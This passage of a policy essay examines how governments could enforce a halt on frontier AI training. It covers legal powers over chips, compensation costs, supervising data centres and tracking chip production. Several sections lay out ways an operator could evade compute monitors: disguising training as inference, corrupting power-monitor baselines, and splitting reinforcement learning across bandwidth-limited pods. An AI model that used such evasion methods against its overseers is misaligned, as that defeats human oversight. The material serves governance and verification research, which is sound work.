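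The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 gives the president broad powers over foreign property once the president declares an emergency. Officials could use it to freeze chips that a Chinese company kept in an American data centre. But freezing leaves ownership unchanged, and the act allows confiscation only from foreigners involved in hostilities or an attack against the United States. The act would be a poor basis for action against an American company using its own chips at home.

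### The order of June 2026

Export controls have already taken AI models out of service. The Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. The department has often used these letters to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

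On 12 June 2026 the US government sent Anthropic a directive requiring the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even if that person worked for Anthropic in the United States. The government believed that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards against misuse. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that a demonstration of the method had exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours.

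Two weeks later, the department let approved organisations use Mythos again, and it lifted the remaining controls at the end of the month. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, among other commitments, as DW reported.

The legal basis was thin. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter: a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies, and a rule about exports that might help foreign military intelligence. The law firm notes that the department had never treated a model itself, as distinct from its parameters or code, as controlled technology. Companies had also been told in three official opinions since 2009 that using software over the internet was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

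Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks the use of export law is plausible but doubts that it covers all remote use of a model. He notes that in January the House of Representatives thought it necessary to pass a bill extending export controls to remote access. He argues that if the federal government wants to switch models on and off, Congress should set the standards and the procedure.

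The order shows that a government can shut down an AI service within hours if the company complies. It is weaker evidence that a government could stop training. Anthropic kept its chips and its other models, and the order became a total ban only because the company could not sort its customers by nationality. Export controls on chips can stop a sale to a foreign buyer, but they cannot stop an American company from using chips it already owns in Virginia with American engineers.

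### Bills in Congress

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would create a more explicit power over models. Representative Ted Lieu introduced the bipartisan bill in July. It would require large AI companies to maintain the technical means to cut off users, stop inference and shut a model down. After a serious incident, the secretary of homeland security could order a company to take any of these steps. Such incidents include a model interfering with a lawful shutdown, or behaving in unintended ways that kill at least ten people or cause $100 million in damage. The department could also write rules requiring companies to be able to slow a model down or reduce its share of computing power.

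A company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

The bill contains no power to take chips. It would also be of limited use for a halt, because it covers only models that are already on sale. It applies if a company offers its model to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, so a laboratory that trained a dangerous model in secret and sold nothing would be exempt. The model must also have taken more than $100 million of computing power to develop. At about $1 million per 10²⁴ FLOP, that is roughly 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the training cap in the MIRI draft.

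The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a US Senate bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced in March 2026, would ban building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress had passed laws on product safety, workers' share of the gains, and the effects on electricity bills and the environment. The ban would cover any site used for AI "at scale", and other sites above 20 megawatts with the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI equipment. Twenty megawatts is enough for about 12,500 H100s, including cooling. The energy secretary could inspect sites and demand documents.

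The bill would also ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centres to countries without comparable laws. But existing data centres could keep running, and the bill would not stop their owners from using them to train larger models. It sets no fine for breaking the moratorium. WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) says the bill is unlikely to advance in either chamber.

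A halt would therefore need a new statute that let an agency supervise or take chips from domestic owners, with money for compensation. Mark and Scher argue that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, does not cover AI hardware but probably does cover AI research. To keep research secret, the government might have to convince a court that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm. The research ban in the MIRI draft would therefore be much harder to defend than its limits on chips.

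### The European Union and China

European law makes a similar distinction between taking property and regulating its use. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights allows expropriation only in the public interest, under a law and with fair compensation paid in good time. National governments would probably have to take the chips, since the EU's treaties leave systems of property ownership to them. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can make a company restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, but this power does not extend to confiscating chips.

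China's constitution also promises compensation when the state takes private property, but owners there have less chance of blocking a seizure because the courts answer to the Communist Party. The 2021 crackdown on bitcoin mining, for example, relied mainly on orders to local officials and power companies. If China and the United States agreed on a halt, China could probably begin enforcing it while the US government was still waiting for Congress to act.

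### The compensation bill

In *Horne*, the US Supreme Court used the normal measure of compensation, which is the property's market value when the government takes it. For AI chips, a rough estimate is

compensation = number of H100-equivalents × price of each.

The five largest owners held about 14.3 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. Estimates of an H100's price range from the $30,000 implied by *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to the $40,000 that Scott Alexander gives in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. But a newer B200 costs $30,000 to $40,000 and does the work of almost 2.3 H100s, so one H100-equivalent costs $13,200 to $17,600 when bought as a B200.

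| Price used | All chips sold by the end of 2025 | Chips of the five largest owners |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | $610–810 billion | $430–570 billion |
| B200, for the same computing power | $270–360 billion | $190–250 billion |

The lower row is probably closer to what a court would award, since few buyers would pay more for an old chip than for the same computing speed in new ones. The American government would owe money only for chips it took, and the five companies keep some of theirs abroad. But the stock of chips has grown since 2025. If computing power grew 2.6-fold in 2026, as it did in an earlier year, the worldwide bill at B200 prices would be about $700–920 billion. These figures leave out servers, buildings and lost profits, though courts do not normally award profits that a business only expected to earn.

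Compensation would cost far less if owners kept their chips under supervision. If a chip loses its value evenly over four years, and moving it to a supervised facility puts it out of action for a month, the owner loses about 2 per cent of the chip's price. Moving every chip in the world would then cost about $6–17 billion in lost use. If the largest companies kept their chips where they were, and only the 3.4 million H100-equivalents outside the named groups had to move, the loss would be about $1–3 billion. Transport, new buildings and inspectors would cost extra.

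Owners would also lose the income from training large models. According to the old figures from Amazon and Google, training and other work besides inference took up between 10 and 40 per cent of AI computing. Compensating owners for this loss would cost a government $27–140 billion at B200 prices. The law probably wouldn't require this compensation, but paying it might persuade the companies not to fight the measure in court.

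### Losses beyond the chips

Confiscation would also take away the services the chips provide. The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. The average answer was $98, which implied a benefit to American users of about $97 billion in 2024. Use has grown greatly since. Anthropic described the model it withdrew in June 2026 as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Supervision would preserve most of these benefits, because companies could keep running existing models.

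Investors would lose money under either approach. On 27 January 2025, Nvidia's market value fell by nearly $600 billion after DeepSeek's success suggested that developers might need fewer chips. That was more than it would cost to buy every AI chip in the world at B200 prices. Nvidia's shares later recovered, but a halt would remove much of the demand for new chips while it lasted. The Takings Clause would not normally require the government to compensate shareholders, or lenders who had financed unfinished data centres, for their losses.

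### Gold in 1933 and guns in 1996

Governments have recalled private property on a large scale before. In April 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt ordered Americans to hand in their gold coins, bullion and gold certificates by 1 May. They could keep up to $100 in coins, and collectors could keep rare ones. Unlike Truman, Roosevelt acted under a law that Congress had just passed. Banks paid the official price of $20.67 an ounce, and anyone who disobeyed risked ten years in prison.

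According to official statistics, the public held about $570 million in gold coin at the end of February 1933 and $287 million in January 1934, so about half came back. People returned much of it in March, before the order, when the Federal Reserve threatened to list those who had withdrawn gold. Some of the missing coins had probably left the country or disappeared years earlier, so nobody knows how many people disobeyed. In January 1934 the government raised the official price to $35 an ounce, and people who had obeyed missed the 69 per cent gain that went to anyone still holding gold.

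Australia banned most semi-automatic rifles and pump-action shotguns in 1996 after a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur. Its constitution requires "just terms" when the federal government acquires property, so the government raised a temporary tax to pay the owners. They handed in about 640,000 guns for roughly A$300 million. The economists Andrew Leigh and Christine Neill estimated that the buyback removed about a fifth of all guns in the country, banned and legal. The share of banned guns that owners surrendered is uncertain because several states had kept incomplete registers or none.

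Most AI chips should be easier to collect than gold or guns, because a few companies own them and a large cluster is hard to hide while it is running. Stored chips also lose value every year, unlike gold, so a prompt offer at the market price would be attractive. But a halt needs much higher compliance than either recall achieved. Roosevelt could change the country's monetary policy with half the gold coins still missing. If half the world's AI chips were not collected, their owners would have about 10 million H100-equivalents, enough to exceed any proposed training cap within days. Companies could also ship chips abroad before the deadline, so a government would have to ban exports before it announced a recall.

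### Surveillance and concentrated power

Opponents fear that a government with these powers would use them for other purposes, and the June order gives them some evidence. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* recounts that Anthropic had earlier refused to drop contract terms forbidding use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. When the export order followed, the defence secretary celebrated it, and according to Rozenshtein the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. This does not prove that the order was a punishment, and the government said it was responding to a serious security flaw. But it had acted through an unpublished letter, and an official later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order, as S&P Global (2026) reported.

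Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thinks the fear of surveillance is exaggerated. He was defending Plan A, a 2026 proposal from the AI Futures Project for the United States and China to supervise chips and slow AI development together. Chip factories, buyers and data centres would register and accept inspections, and owners would need permission to resell chips. The United States already regulates drugs such as Xanax and Adderall in much the same way. Alexander concedes that the drug rules cause a lot of paperwork and occasional shortages, but says they have not created a police state and that a month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14. He guesses that chip regulation would raise prices by a few per cent.

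He also notes that the Trump administration introduced several similar checks on chip buyers in January 2026. As far as he knows, the people who called Plan A dystopian did not comment on these checks.

Some of Alexander's Astral Codex Ten readers were unconvinced. One, who runs old server hardware at home, feared having to register it or accept locks on what it could compute. Another predicted that manufacturers would design chips just below any legal limit, and that officials would respond by widening the rules until they covered nearly every computer. American export controls have partly followed this pattern, although the government never extended them to ordinary computers. Alexander accepts that Plan A might have to tax consumer hardware or require changes to its design if sales grew much faster than expected.

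His comparison with medicines works best for a few large companies. It is less reassuring about the MIRI draft, which would cover clusters of more than 16 H100s and also track AI researchers. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that limiting private ownership would be a loss, but point out that few individuals would notice a limit of eight H100s, since nine cost at least $270,000. However, a search for small hidden clusters could bring inspectors and requests for electricity records to many people who own no AI chips.

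Alexander responds to concerns about the concentration of power much as Scher and colleagues do, by arguing that the alternative is worse. He expects an unregulated race to end with one company, or the government that controls it, far ahead of everyone else. Plan A would make developers publish their research and share computing power among several countries, so that perhaps ten to fifteen companies had similar models. But he admits that a less idealistic government could adopt the plan's ban on new downloadable models and leave out the parts that spread power. A legislature could reduce that risk by putting the controls and the safeguards in one statute with a fixed expiry date, though a halt that might last decades would then depend on repeated votes to renew it.

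## Removing, switching off or supervising the chips

Once a government has found a cluster and has the legal power to act, it can destroy the chips, store them elsewhere, cut their power on site, or let them run under supervision. These options differ mainly in how many AI services the public would keep and how much warning the world would have if the owner or the owner's government broke the rules.

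### Comparing the four treatments

The costs in the table cover all AI chips sold by the end of 2025, valued at the price of B200s with the same total computing power. The figures for lost use assume that a chip loses its value evenly over four years. Most of the times given are rough estimates.

| | Destroy | Store elsewhere | Power off in place | Supervise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $270–360 billion, once | $70–90 billion a year in lost use, plus transport and warehouses | $70–90 billion a year in lost use | Inspectors, equipment and lost income from large training runs |
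| Speed | Months | Months | Hours, once officials are on site | One day for the largest sites and up to two years for the smallest, in the MIRI draft |
| Staff | Witnesses until the work is done | Movers, then guards | A few inspectors per site | Resident inspectors and technical analysts |
| AI services kept | None | None | None | Most existing ones |
| Breakout time | Time to make and install new chips, then train | Weeks or months to reinstall, then train | Hours or days to restart, then train | Training time only |

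Destruction requires the least oversight afterwards, because destroyed chips don't need guarding. But it is irreversible, and it gives much more warning of a banned training run only if the chip factories close too. About 32,000 H100s could finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the highest proposed cap, in a year. At the rate Broadcom shipped TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, it alone could replace that much computing power in about a day and a half.

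Stored chips can be used later, though they lose value every year. Storing them is also laborious, because a site with 100,000 H100s has 12,500 eight-chip servers, which at about 130 kilograms each weigh more than 1,600 tonnes. The warning time would depend on who guarded the warehouse, since a government could seize chips stored on its own territory. Scher and colleagues mention moving important AI infrastructure to third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if the owner's government left the agreement.

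Cutting the power is the quickest option and the easiest to check, because a chip without power can't compute. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, describes it as a last resort for states that don't trust the monitoring of each other's chips. Inspectors from the rival state would confirm that the chips were off. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart also reserve it for emergencies and transitions, because AI may by then be supporting critical services.

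Supervision keeps most of those services but needs far more people. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission places two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant. AI sites might need more, because rival governments would each want their own staff. If two governments each kept one inspector on duty at all hours, and each post took five people to cover the shifts, a site would need ten. If all 335 to 1,325 declared data centres of at least 10 megawatts housed AI chips, they would then need about 3,400 to 13,000 inspectors. Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement to become more expensive as the size limit falls, because more owners could break the rules.

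### Breakout time and the idle-chip objection

For chips that already exist, the time from a government's decision to break out until it has a forbidden model is roughly

breakout time = time to regain the chips + time to restart them + training time.

Supervised chips are already running, so the warning time is only as long as the training run. A site with 100,000 H100s would need under three hours to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and 117 days to reach 10²⁷. A million H100s would need 117 days to reach 10²⁸. Nobody knows how much computation a superintelligence would take, so the warning could range from hours to years. Switching the chips off would add only a few days, but it is useful when inspectors can't tell what the chips are doing.

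Critics of a halt also object that idle chips would allow a sudden jump in AI abilities when the halt ended or collapsed. Researchers often call this a hardware overhang. If the world's computing power kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would grow almost 18-fold during a three-year halt. A developer with the same share of it as before could then immediately train a model with almost 18 times as much computation, skipping the intermediate models that might have revealed a danger. The objection also applies to supervised chips, because their operators could switch them from inference to training.

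A planned ending could avoid most of the jump. Governments could raise the training cap in steps and test the models at each step. The MIRI draft also allows its governing council to limit chip production to replacements and a modest expansion, so the stock of chips would grow more slowly than before. The draft's research restrictions would limit how much better algorithms add to the jump.

These measures would help less if the agreement collapsed suddenly. Under the draft, a country must give twelve months' notice before withdrawing. During that time it must hand over its covered clusters and chipmaking equipment, or make them permanently inoperable under supervision. But a government that wants to race has little reason to comply. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the precedent of North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

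They list stronger options that the draft doesn't require. The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's clusters, or all new chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include some form of kill switch. A kill switch would lengthen the breakout time without stopping ordinary services, but a rival could use it to shut those services down in a dispute, and hackers would have a strong reason to attack it.

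Scher and colleagues prefer supervision to destruction, even though supervision leaves a shorter breakout time. That choice depends on inspectors noticing a violation quickly and other governments being able to respond before the training finishes. With a large site and a low cap, the training could take less time than a single inspector's shift.

### The MIRI draft's timetable

An appendix to the MIRI draft brings clusters under monitoring in order of size. Each group's deadline closely matches the time its smallest cluster would need to reach the training cap.

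| Deadline | Clusters under monitoring | Time for the smallest to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | What happens to the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | More than 10,000 H100-equivalents | 28 hours | They usually stay where they are |
| Day 10 | More than 1,000 | 12 days | Not specified |
| Day 100 | More than 100 | 117 days | They move to a larger monitored facility |
| Year 2 | More than 16 | 2 years | They move to a larger monitored facility |

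Starting with the largest sites quickly brings most of the world's chips under monitoring, because a few facilities hold them. But larger clusters within each group could finish a forbidden run before their deadline. A cluster of 9,000 H100s would need 31 hours per run, so it could complete almost seven between day 1 and day 10. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that a staged process gives states more opportunity to hide chips.

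The timetable assumes that before the agreement takes effect, governments will already be tracking clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents, training inspectors and preparing buildings to receive chips. On day 1, owners of all covered clusters would have to report them, and officials would go to the major data centres to stop anyone removing chips.

Article V of the same draft gives each country 120 days to locate, list and consolidate every covered cluster, including those that the appendix leaves until the second year. The article and the appendix partly agree, since under the appendix owners should have reported every cluster by day 100. But the owner of 50 chips could follow the appendix and still be in breach of Article V on day 121. Negotiators would have to decide whether 120 days is the deadline for reporting small clusters or for moving them.

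The draft also sets rules for tracking chips once inspectors have found them. Each country must keep a register of the location, type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. It must update the register at least every 90 days. Anyone moving chips, even within a country, must give 14 days' notice and wait for approval from the agreement's technical body. Inspectors may watch the move. In an emergency, the owner may move the chips first and report the move as soon as practicable.

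Broken and surplus chips count as working chips until the technical body has certified their destruction. Owners may not destroy chips without oversight or sell parts from them without permission. Otherwise an owner could report a chip as broken and then repair it at a secret site. Governments could buy broken chips at a reduced price to give owners a reason to hand them over.

### Two clusters under the rules

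Before day 1, a company with 100,000 H100s on one site could install cameras and devices that limit the connections between chips, so that inspectors would only have to check the equipment. When they arrived, the company would keep its chips and continue to serve customers but would have to stop any training run above the cap. The site could finish a forbidden run in less than three hours, so the inspectors would have little time to learn how the site worked. Under the power-off rule, they would have to shut down any chips whose work they couldn't verify.

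The company would then compile a register of 100,000 serial numbers. If 5 per cent of its chips failed each year, it would need about 5,000 destruction certificates a year, or 14 a day. Inspectors could check the register by sampling. If someone had removed 1,000 chips, a random check of 300 serial numbers would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. If only 16 were gone, inspectors would have to check about 17,000 for the same chance. Cameras and guards at the exits would therefore be more practical for preventing small thefts. Inspectors would also need seals or tags that are hard to copy, because an owner could put a missing chip's serial number on a cheaper one.

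A university with 200 H100s in 25 servers would face more disruption. It would report the cluster on day 1 and have to bring it under monitoring by day 100, although the chips could reach the training cap in 58 days. The cluster is below 1,000 H100-equivalents, so the university would have to move it. It couldn't avoid this by dividing the chips into 13 small groups, because the draft forbids splitting a cluster to escape the rules.

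The university would give notice at least two weeks before the move. The servers weigh a little over three tonnes, so a single lorry could carry them, and an inspector would go with it. At the larger data centre, staff would check the serial numbers and reconnect the machines. The university would still own the chips, and its researchers would use them over the internet, as many already use rented computing power. They would need approval for any training run above 10²² FLOP, which the whole cluster could reach in about 14 hours. Research groups working with confidential medical records might have to get new permission to process them at another site.

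### Telling inference from training

After the move, inspectors would have to distinguish permitted inference from forbidden training. They have several methods, which differ in how much they reveal about what the chips are doing and how much of the owner's confidential information they expose.

**Inspectors and cameras.** Inspectors can count chips, check cables and watch for tampering, but they can't see what a chip is calculating. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already combines inspections with more than 1,400 cameras and over 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities. Staff can provide information that cameras can't. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, any of whom might report a forbidden run. They warn that fewer people will need to know about a run as AI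 takes over more of the engineering.

Foreign inspectors could also spy on the sites they visit. The MIRI draft would allow more automated monitoring and less physical access at military, intelligence and other sensitive sites. Scher and colleagues admit that other owners might find this unfair.

**Slower links between chips.** Chips exchange far more data during training than a chatbot sends in its answers. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest dividing a data centre into pods of about 128 chips. Links within each pod would stay fast, but the pod's outside connection would be fast enough only for sending answers, not for training.

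If a pod's outside connection were limited to one megabyte a second, the pod could still send out more than 100,000 words a second. Sending the 20 gigabytes of corrections for a 10-billion-parameter model once would take 5.6 hours, though, so an ordinary training run that exchanged corrections 100,000 times would take more than 60 years. Inspectors could enforce the limit with modified networking equipment and cameras, without seeing the owner's code. But it would also interfere with permitted services that send images or video.

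A 128-chip pod could reach a low training cap in a practical amount of time without exchanging data with other pods. At half speed, 128 H100s would need only 91 days to reach the MIRI draft's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, though they would need about 250 years to reach 10²⁷. A 16-chip pod would need two years to reach the MIRI cap, but its 1,280 gigabytes of memory would barely hold a trillion-parameter model at 8 bits per parameter, so the largest existing models might no longer run. New training methods that exchange corrections less often would weaken the limit further.

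**Accounting for every hour.** An operator could record every job to show that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. Inspectors would check the record by rerunning randomly chosen parts of the declared jobs and comparing the results. Because this requires the operator's code and model, they would have to do it in a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak either. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes a similar scheme that combines such a data centre with simple monitoring devices at the sites being checked. Inspectors would need further tests to catch an operator who faked results for a job that never ran.

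How accurately inspectors must account for chip use depends on the training cap. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes about 281 million H100-hours, or 32 per cent of a year's work at a site with 100,000 chips. Inspectors could miss a good deal of the site's chip use and still notice a run that large. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes only 281,000 H100-hours, or 0.03 per cent of the site's year. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for activities that use thousands of chips for months, and they expect measurements from outside the chips to work best where a small amount of unexplained chip use is acceptable. Under the MIRI draft's cap, leaving 0.03 per cent of the site's yearly chip use unexplained could hide an entire forbidden run.

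**Recording network traffic.** Inspectors could attach devices that copy a random sample of the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared jobs. Capturing all of this traffic would require manufacturers to redesign equipment close to the chips, and inspectors would need the key to use any encrypted traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a simpler design that records the traffic on a data centre's link to the outside world. Inspectors could check the operator's declarations against this record, but they would still need another method, such as rerunning jobs, to establish what the chips had computed.

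**Measuring electricity.** Training and inference draw power in different patterns, so measuring electricity use could help inspectors tell them apart. Scher and Thiergart warn that an operator could disguise training as inference, for example by making it 20 per cent slower. They suggest recording the power use of approved work while inspectors can see the code, then checking later power use against that record.

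The mathematician Tom Kimpson tested this idea in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) by clamping a sensor around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recording 23.4 hours of current. The detection program learned only from permitted work, but it flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second samples that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. When Kimpson hid short bursts of training among permitted inference, the program detected all 188 bursts, with a median delay of three seconds.

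Two other studies from 2026, which Kimpson cites, trained their programs on examples of both training and inference. The programs were 97 to 98 per cent accurate in ordinary tests, but one detected only 43 per cent of samples of training that were disguised in a way it had not seen before. Teaching a program to recognise permitted work therefore seems more promising than trying to anticipate every disguise.

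Kimpson's monitor is not yet ready for a large data centre. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day, although a single alarm is too few for a reliable estimate. The operator could also corrupt the recordings of permitted work that set the alarm threshold. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to these recordings, the monitor missed every sample of one kind of hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong. The model had only 168 million parameters, and Kimpson did not test an operator who adjusted the disguise to defeat the monitor.

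**Controls built into chips.** A chip could sign a certificate stating which model, code and data it had used, or be designed not to run without a valid licence. The certificate would give inspectors the clearest view of the chip's work, but they would be relying on a record produced by the chip itself. Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features of current AI chips could withstand a determined government. Intel counted 55 weaknesses in its own and AMD's comparable security technology in 2024. Manufacturers often can't repair such a flaw after production, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

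Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Interim Report*, propose adding a simpler security processor beside the AI chip and sealing both in one case. The security processor would check everything going in and out of the AI chip. If someone opened the case, the processor would erase its secret keys and blow tiny fuses to disable the AI chip permanently. Changing the rules it enforced would require signatures from an agreed number of parties, and the chip would stop unless its owner installed updates regularly, perhaps every three months. Owners could always return to a basic version that limited only cluster size, so that governments could not use updates to impose ever stricter rules.

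### How ready the methods are

| Method | Readiness in late 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors, chip counts and cameras | Usable now | They can't show what a chip is computing |
| Slower links | Possible with small changes to existing equipment | A single pod could reach a low cap |
| Rerunning declared jobs | Needs a data centre that both sides trust | Requires access to code and models |
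| Recording network traffic | Partial versions possible, full coverage needs new hardware | Encryption and traffic inside the chips |
| Measuring electricity | Tested on single chips | False alarms and corrupted recordings |
| Certificates for inference | Two to three years if regulators require them | They don't prove that the chips did nothing else |
| Robust controls in or beside chips | Perhaps 2027–2030, plus time for installation | Attacks by governments |

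The last estimate starts from *Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers. They expected that developing controls that could resist a capable government cheating in secret would take two to five years, or until 2026 to 2029, but thought less secure versions might be ready within months. Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress by late 2025 and thought another two to five years was the more relevant estimate, which gives 2027 to 2030.

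Installing the controls would take longer. Aarne and colleagues thought new chips might take four years to replace the old ones. Scher and colleagues hope that adding the controls to existing chips would take only one or two years if governments had already located the chips. On these estimates, existing data centres would get robust controls between about 2028 and 2032.

Certificates for inference are closer to being ready because the security hardware already exists. *Beyond Training* (2026) estimates that companies could meet a legal requirement for them within two to three years. Google and Amazon offer protected computing to their cloud customers but have not extended it to their main AI model services, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic documents such a feature. These certificates would prove that a particular model produced a particular answer, but would not rule out that the same chips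 were used to train another model at other times.

A halt that began in 2026 would therefore rely on inspectors, cameras and slower links, supplemented by electricity measurements. These measures could probably give reasonable assurance that a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP was being observed, since a forbidden run would occupy a large part of even a very large site. To enforce the MIRI draft's cap, inspectors would have to divide data centres into very small pods or switch off many more chips.

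### Where the distinction weakens

The MIRI draft counts all reinforcement learning as training, but most of the chips involved may spend their time generating attempts at tasks, much as they would generate answers for customers. An operator could therefore train a model across many pods despite the slow links between them. Hundreds of pods could write attempts and send the text to one pod that calculated the changes to the parameters. At one megabyte a second, sending all the new parameters of a 10-billion-parameter model back to the other pods would take 5.6 hours, so the operator could update those pods about four times a day. Some common methods train only a small number of added parameters. If these amounted to 1 per cent of the model, sending them would take about three minutes.

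Electricity measurements might catch the pod that adjusted the parameters, but not the others, which would be doing real inference. A recorder on the data centre's outside link would miss text passed between pods inside the building. Supervisors would have to either record the traffic between pods and check that the text went to customers, or limit how often an operator could load new parameters. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that their link limits might stop working if developers change how they build AI.

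Inference also becomes a concern if existing models can do research that the agreement forbids. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes using automated filters to check all inference on such models, including users' questions, the models' answers and their use of software tools. AI companies already use filters to look for people trying to make biological weapons. But these filters would have to distinguish forbidden AI research from ordinary programming and mathematics, and they would check the conversations of everyone who used the models.

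## Tracking new chips and stopping smuggling

Supervising every existing chip would achieve little if factories kept selling new ones to anyone. At the 2.6-fold yearly growth assumed earlier, manufacturers added about 32 million H100-equivalents during 2026 to the 2025 stock of 20.2 million, or 88,000 a day. If a government confiscated that entire 2025 stock but left the market open, buyers would replace it in less than eight months at that rate.

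New chips are easier to control than old ones in one respect. They all pass through a few companies before anyone can hide them.

### From design to data centre

The table is ordered by stage of chip manufacture. Koopmanschap and Barten mention most of the companies in the first four rows, and they base their case for tracking chips on how few such companies there are.

| Stage | Dominant companies | What an inspector could count |
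|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD, Google with Broadcom, Amazon; Huawei in China | Designs sent to factories, and the size of each order |
| Fabrication | TSMC, using ASML's machines | Silicon wafers, and working processors per wafer |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) delivered to each customer |
| Packaging | TSMC | Finished chips, each with its own identifier |
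| Server assembly | Supermicro, Dell, Foxconn, Quanta and others | Chips in each server, and the buyer |
| Data centre | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | Installed chips, compared with delivery records |

Nvidia has no factories, so it sends its processor designs to TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes almost all of the world's most advanced processors. TSMC prints the circuits on silicon wafers 300 millimetres across, using extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. An H100's processor covers 814 square millimetres, so about 63 fit on a wafer, and a million H100s need at least 16,000 wafers.

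Wafers are easy to count, but some of their processors are defective, and the factory knows best how many. If it understated the share that worked by five percentage points, it could divert 50,000 working processors from every million it printed.

Memory deliveries provide an independent check on the number of chips made. An H100 uses five working stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). If memory makers delivered 5.5 million stacks for a batch of a million H100s, the extra half million would be enough for another 100,000 chips, so inspectors would ask to see those stacks in storage or as scrap. To hide diverted chips, TSMC would need memory companies in South Korea or the United States to falsify their records to match.

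Packaging joins the processor and its memory on a single base. TSMC dominates this step too, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no alternative of comparable scale or yield. A chip register could best start at this step, because the parts become a usable chip here and the final test can record a permanent identifier for each one. Chips are harder to control at the next stage, where many companies assemble servers and distributors resell them.

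Much of the counting would have to take place in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan declare itself bound by the AI rules and accept inspections, similar to its arrangement for nuclear facilities. Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect those facilities under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States.

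### Tracking, capping or halting production

Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would track chip production. Only two, by Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Scher and colleagues, would also cap it.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect tracking to be technically sufficient today if governments add two rules. The first would normally bar any transfer of chips or chipmaking equipment out of the supervised system, and the second would halt production at any factory that inspectors could not track. The register follows individual chips, so it still works if the limit on cluster size is lowered, although a thief would then need to steal fewer chips in transit to exceed it. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility and leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty disputes, which have caused much of the trouble with American export controls.

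A production cap limits the damage from leaks. Suppose a halt began at the end of 2026 with about 52 million H100-equivalents in the world, and 5 per cent of them failed each year. If production were capped at replacing those failures, factories would make 2.6 million H100-equivalents a year, and if 1 per cent of those leaked, 26,000 would be lost annually. If factories continued at their 2026 rate and the same share leaked, about 320,000 would be lost annually.

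Stopping production altogether would end these leaks, and inspectors could check an idle packaging line more easily than a register of millions of chips. But the stock of chips would shrink by almost a quarter in five years, and AI services would have to shrink with it unless software became more efficient. TSMC's advanced factories also make processors for phones and laptops, so a government could limit the harm to other industries by closing only the packaging and memory lines for AI chips.

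Koopmanschap and Barten treat a production halt as a fallback in case tracking fails. They think nobody could secretly build a factory for leading AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex. Secret factories would become more feasible if algorithms improved enough for simpler chips to suffice. Even then, Koopmanschap and Barten expect a factory to be easier to find than the small clusters it supplied.

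### American export controls since 2022

No country has tracked AI chips in this way. The best available test of a chip restriction is the American attempt to keep advanced chips from China, which has now lasted four years.

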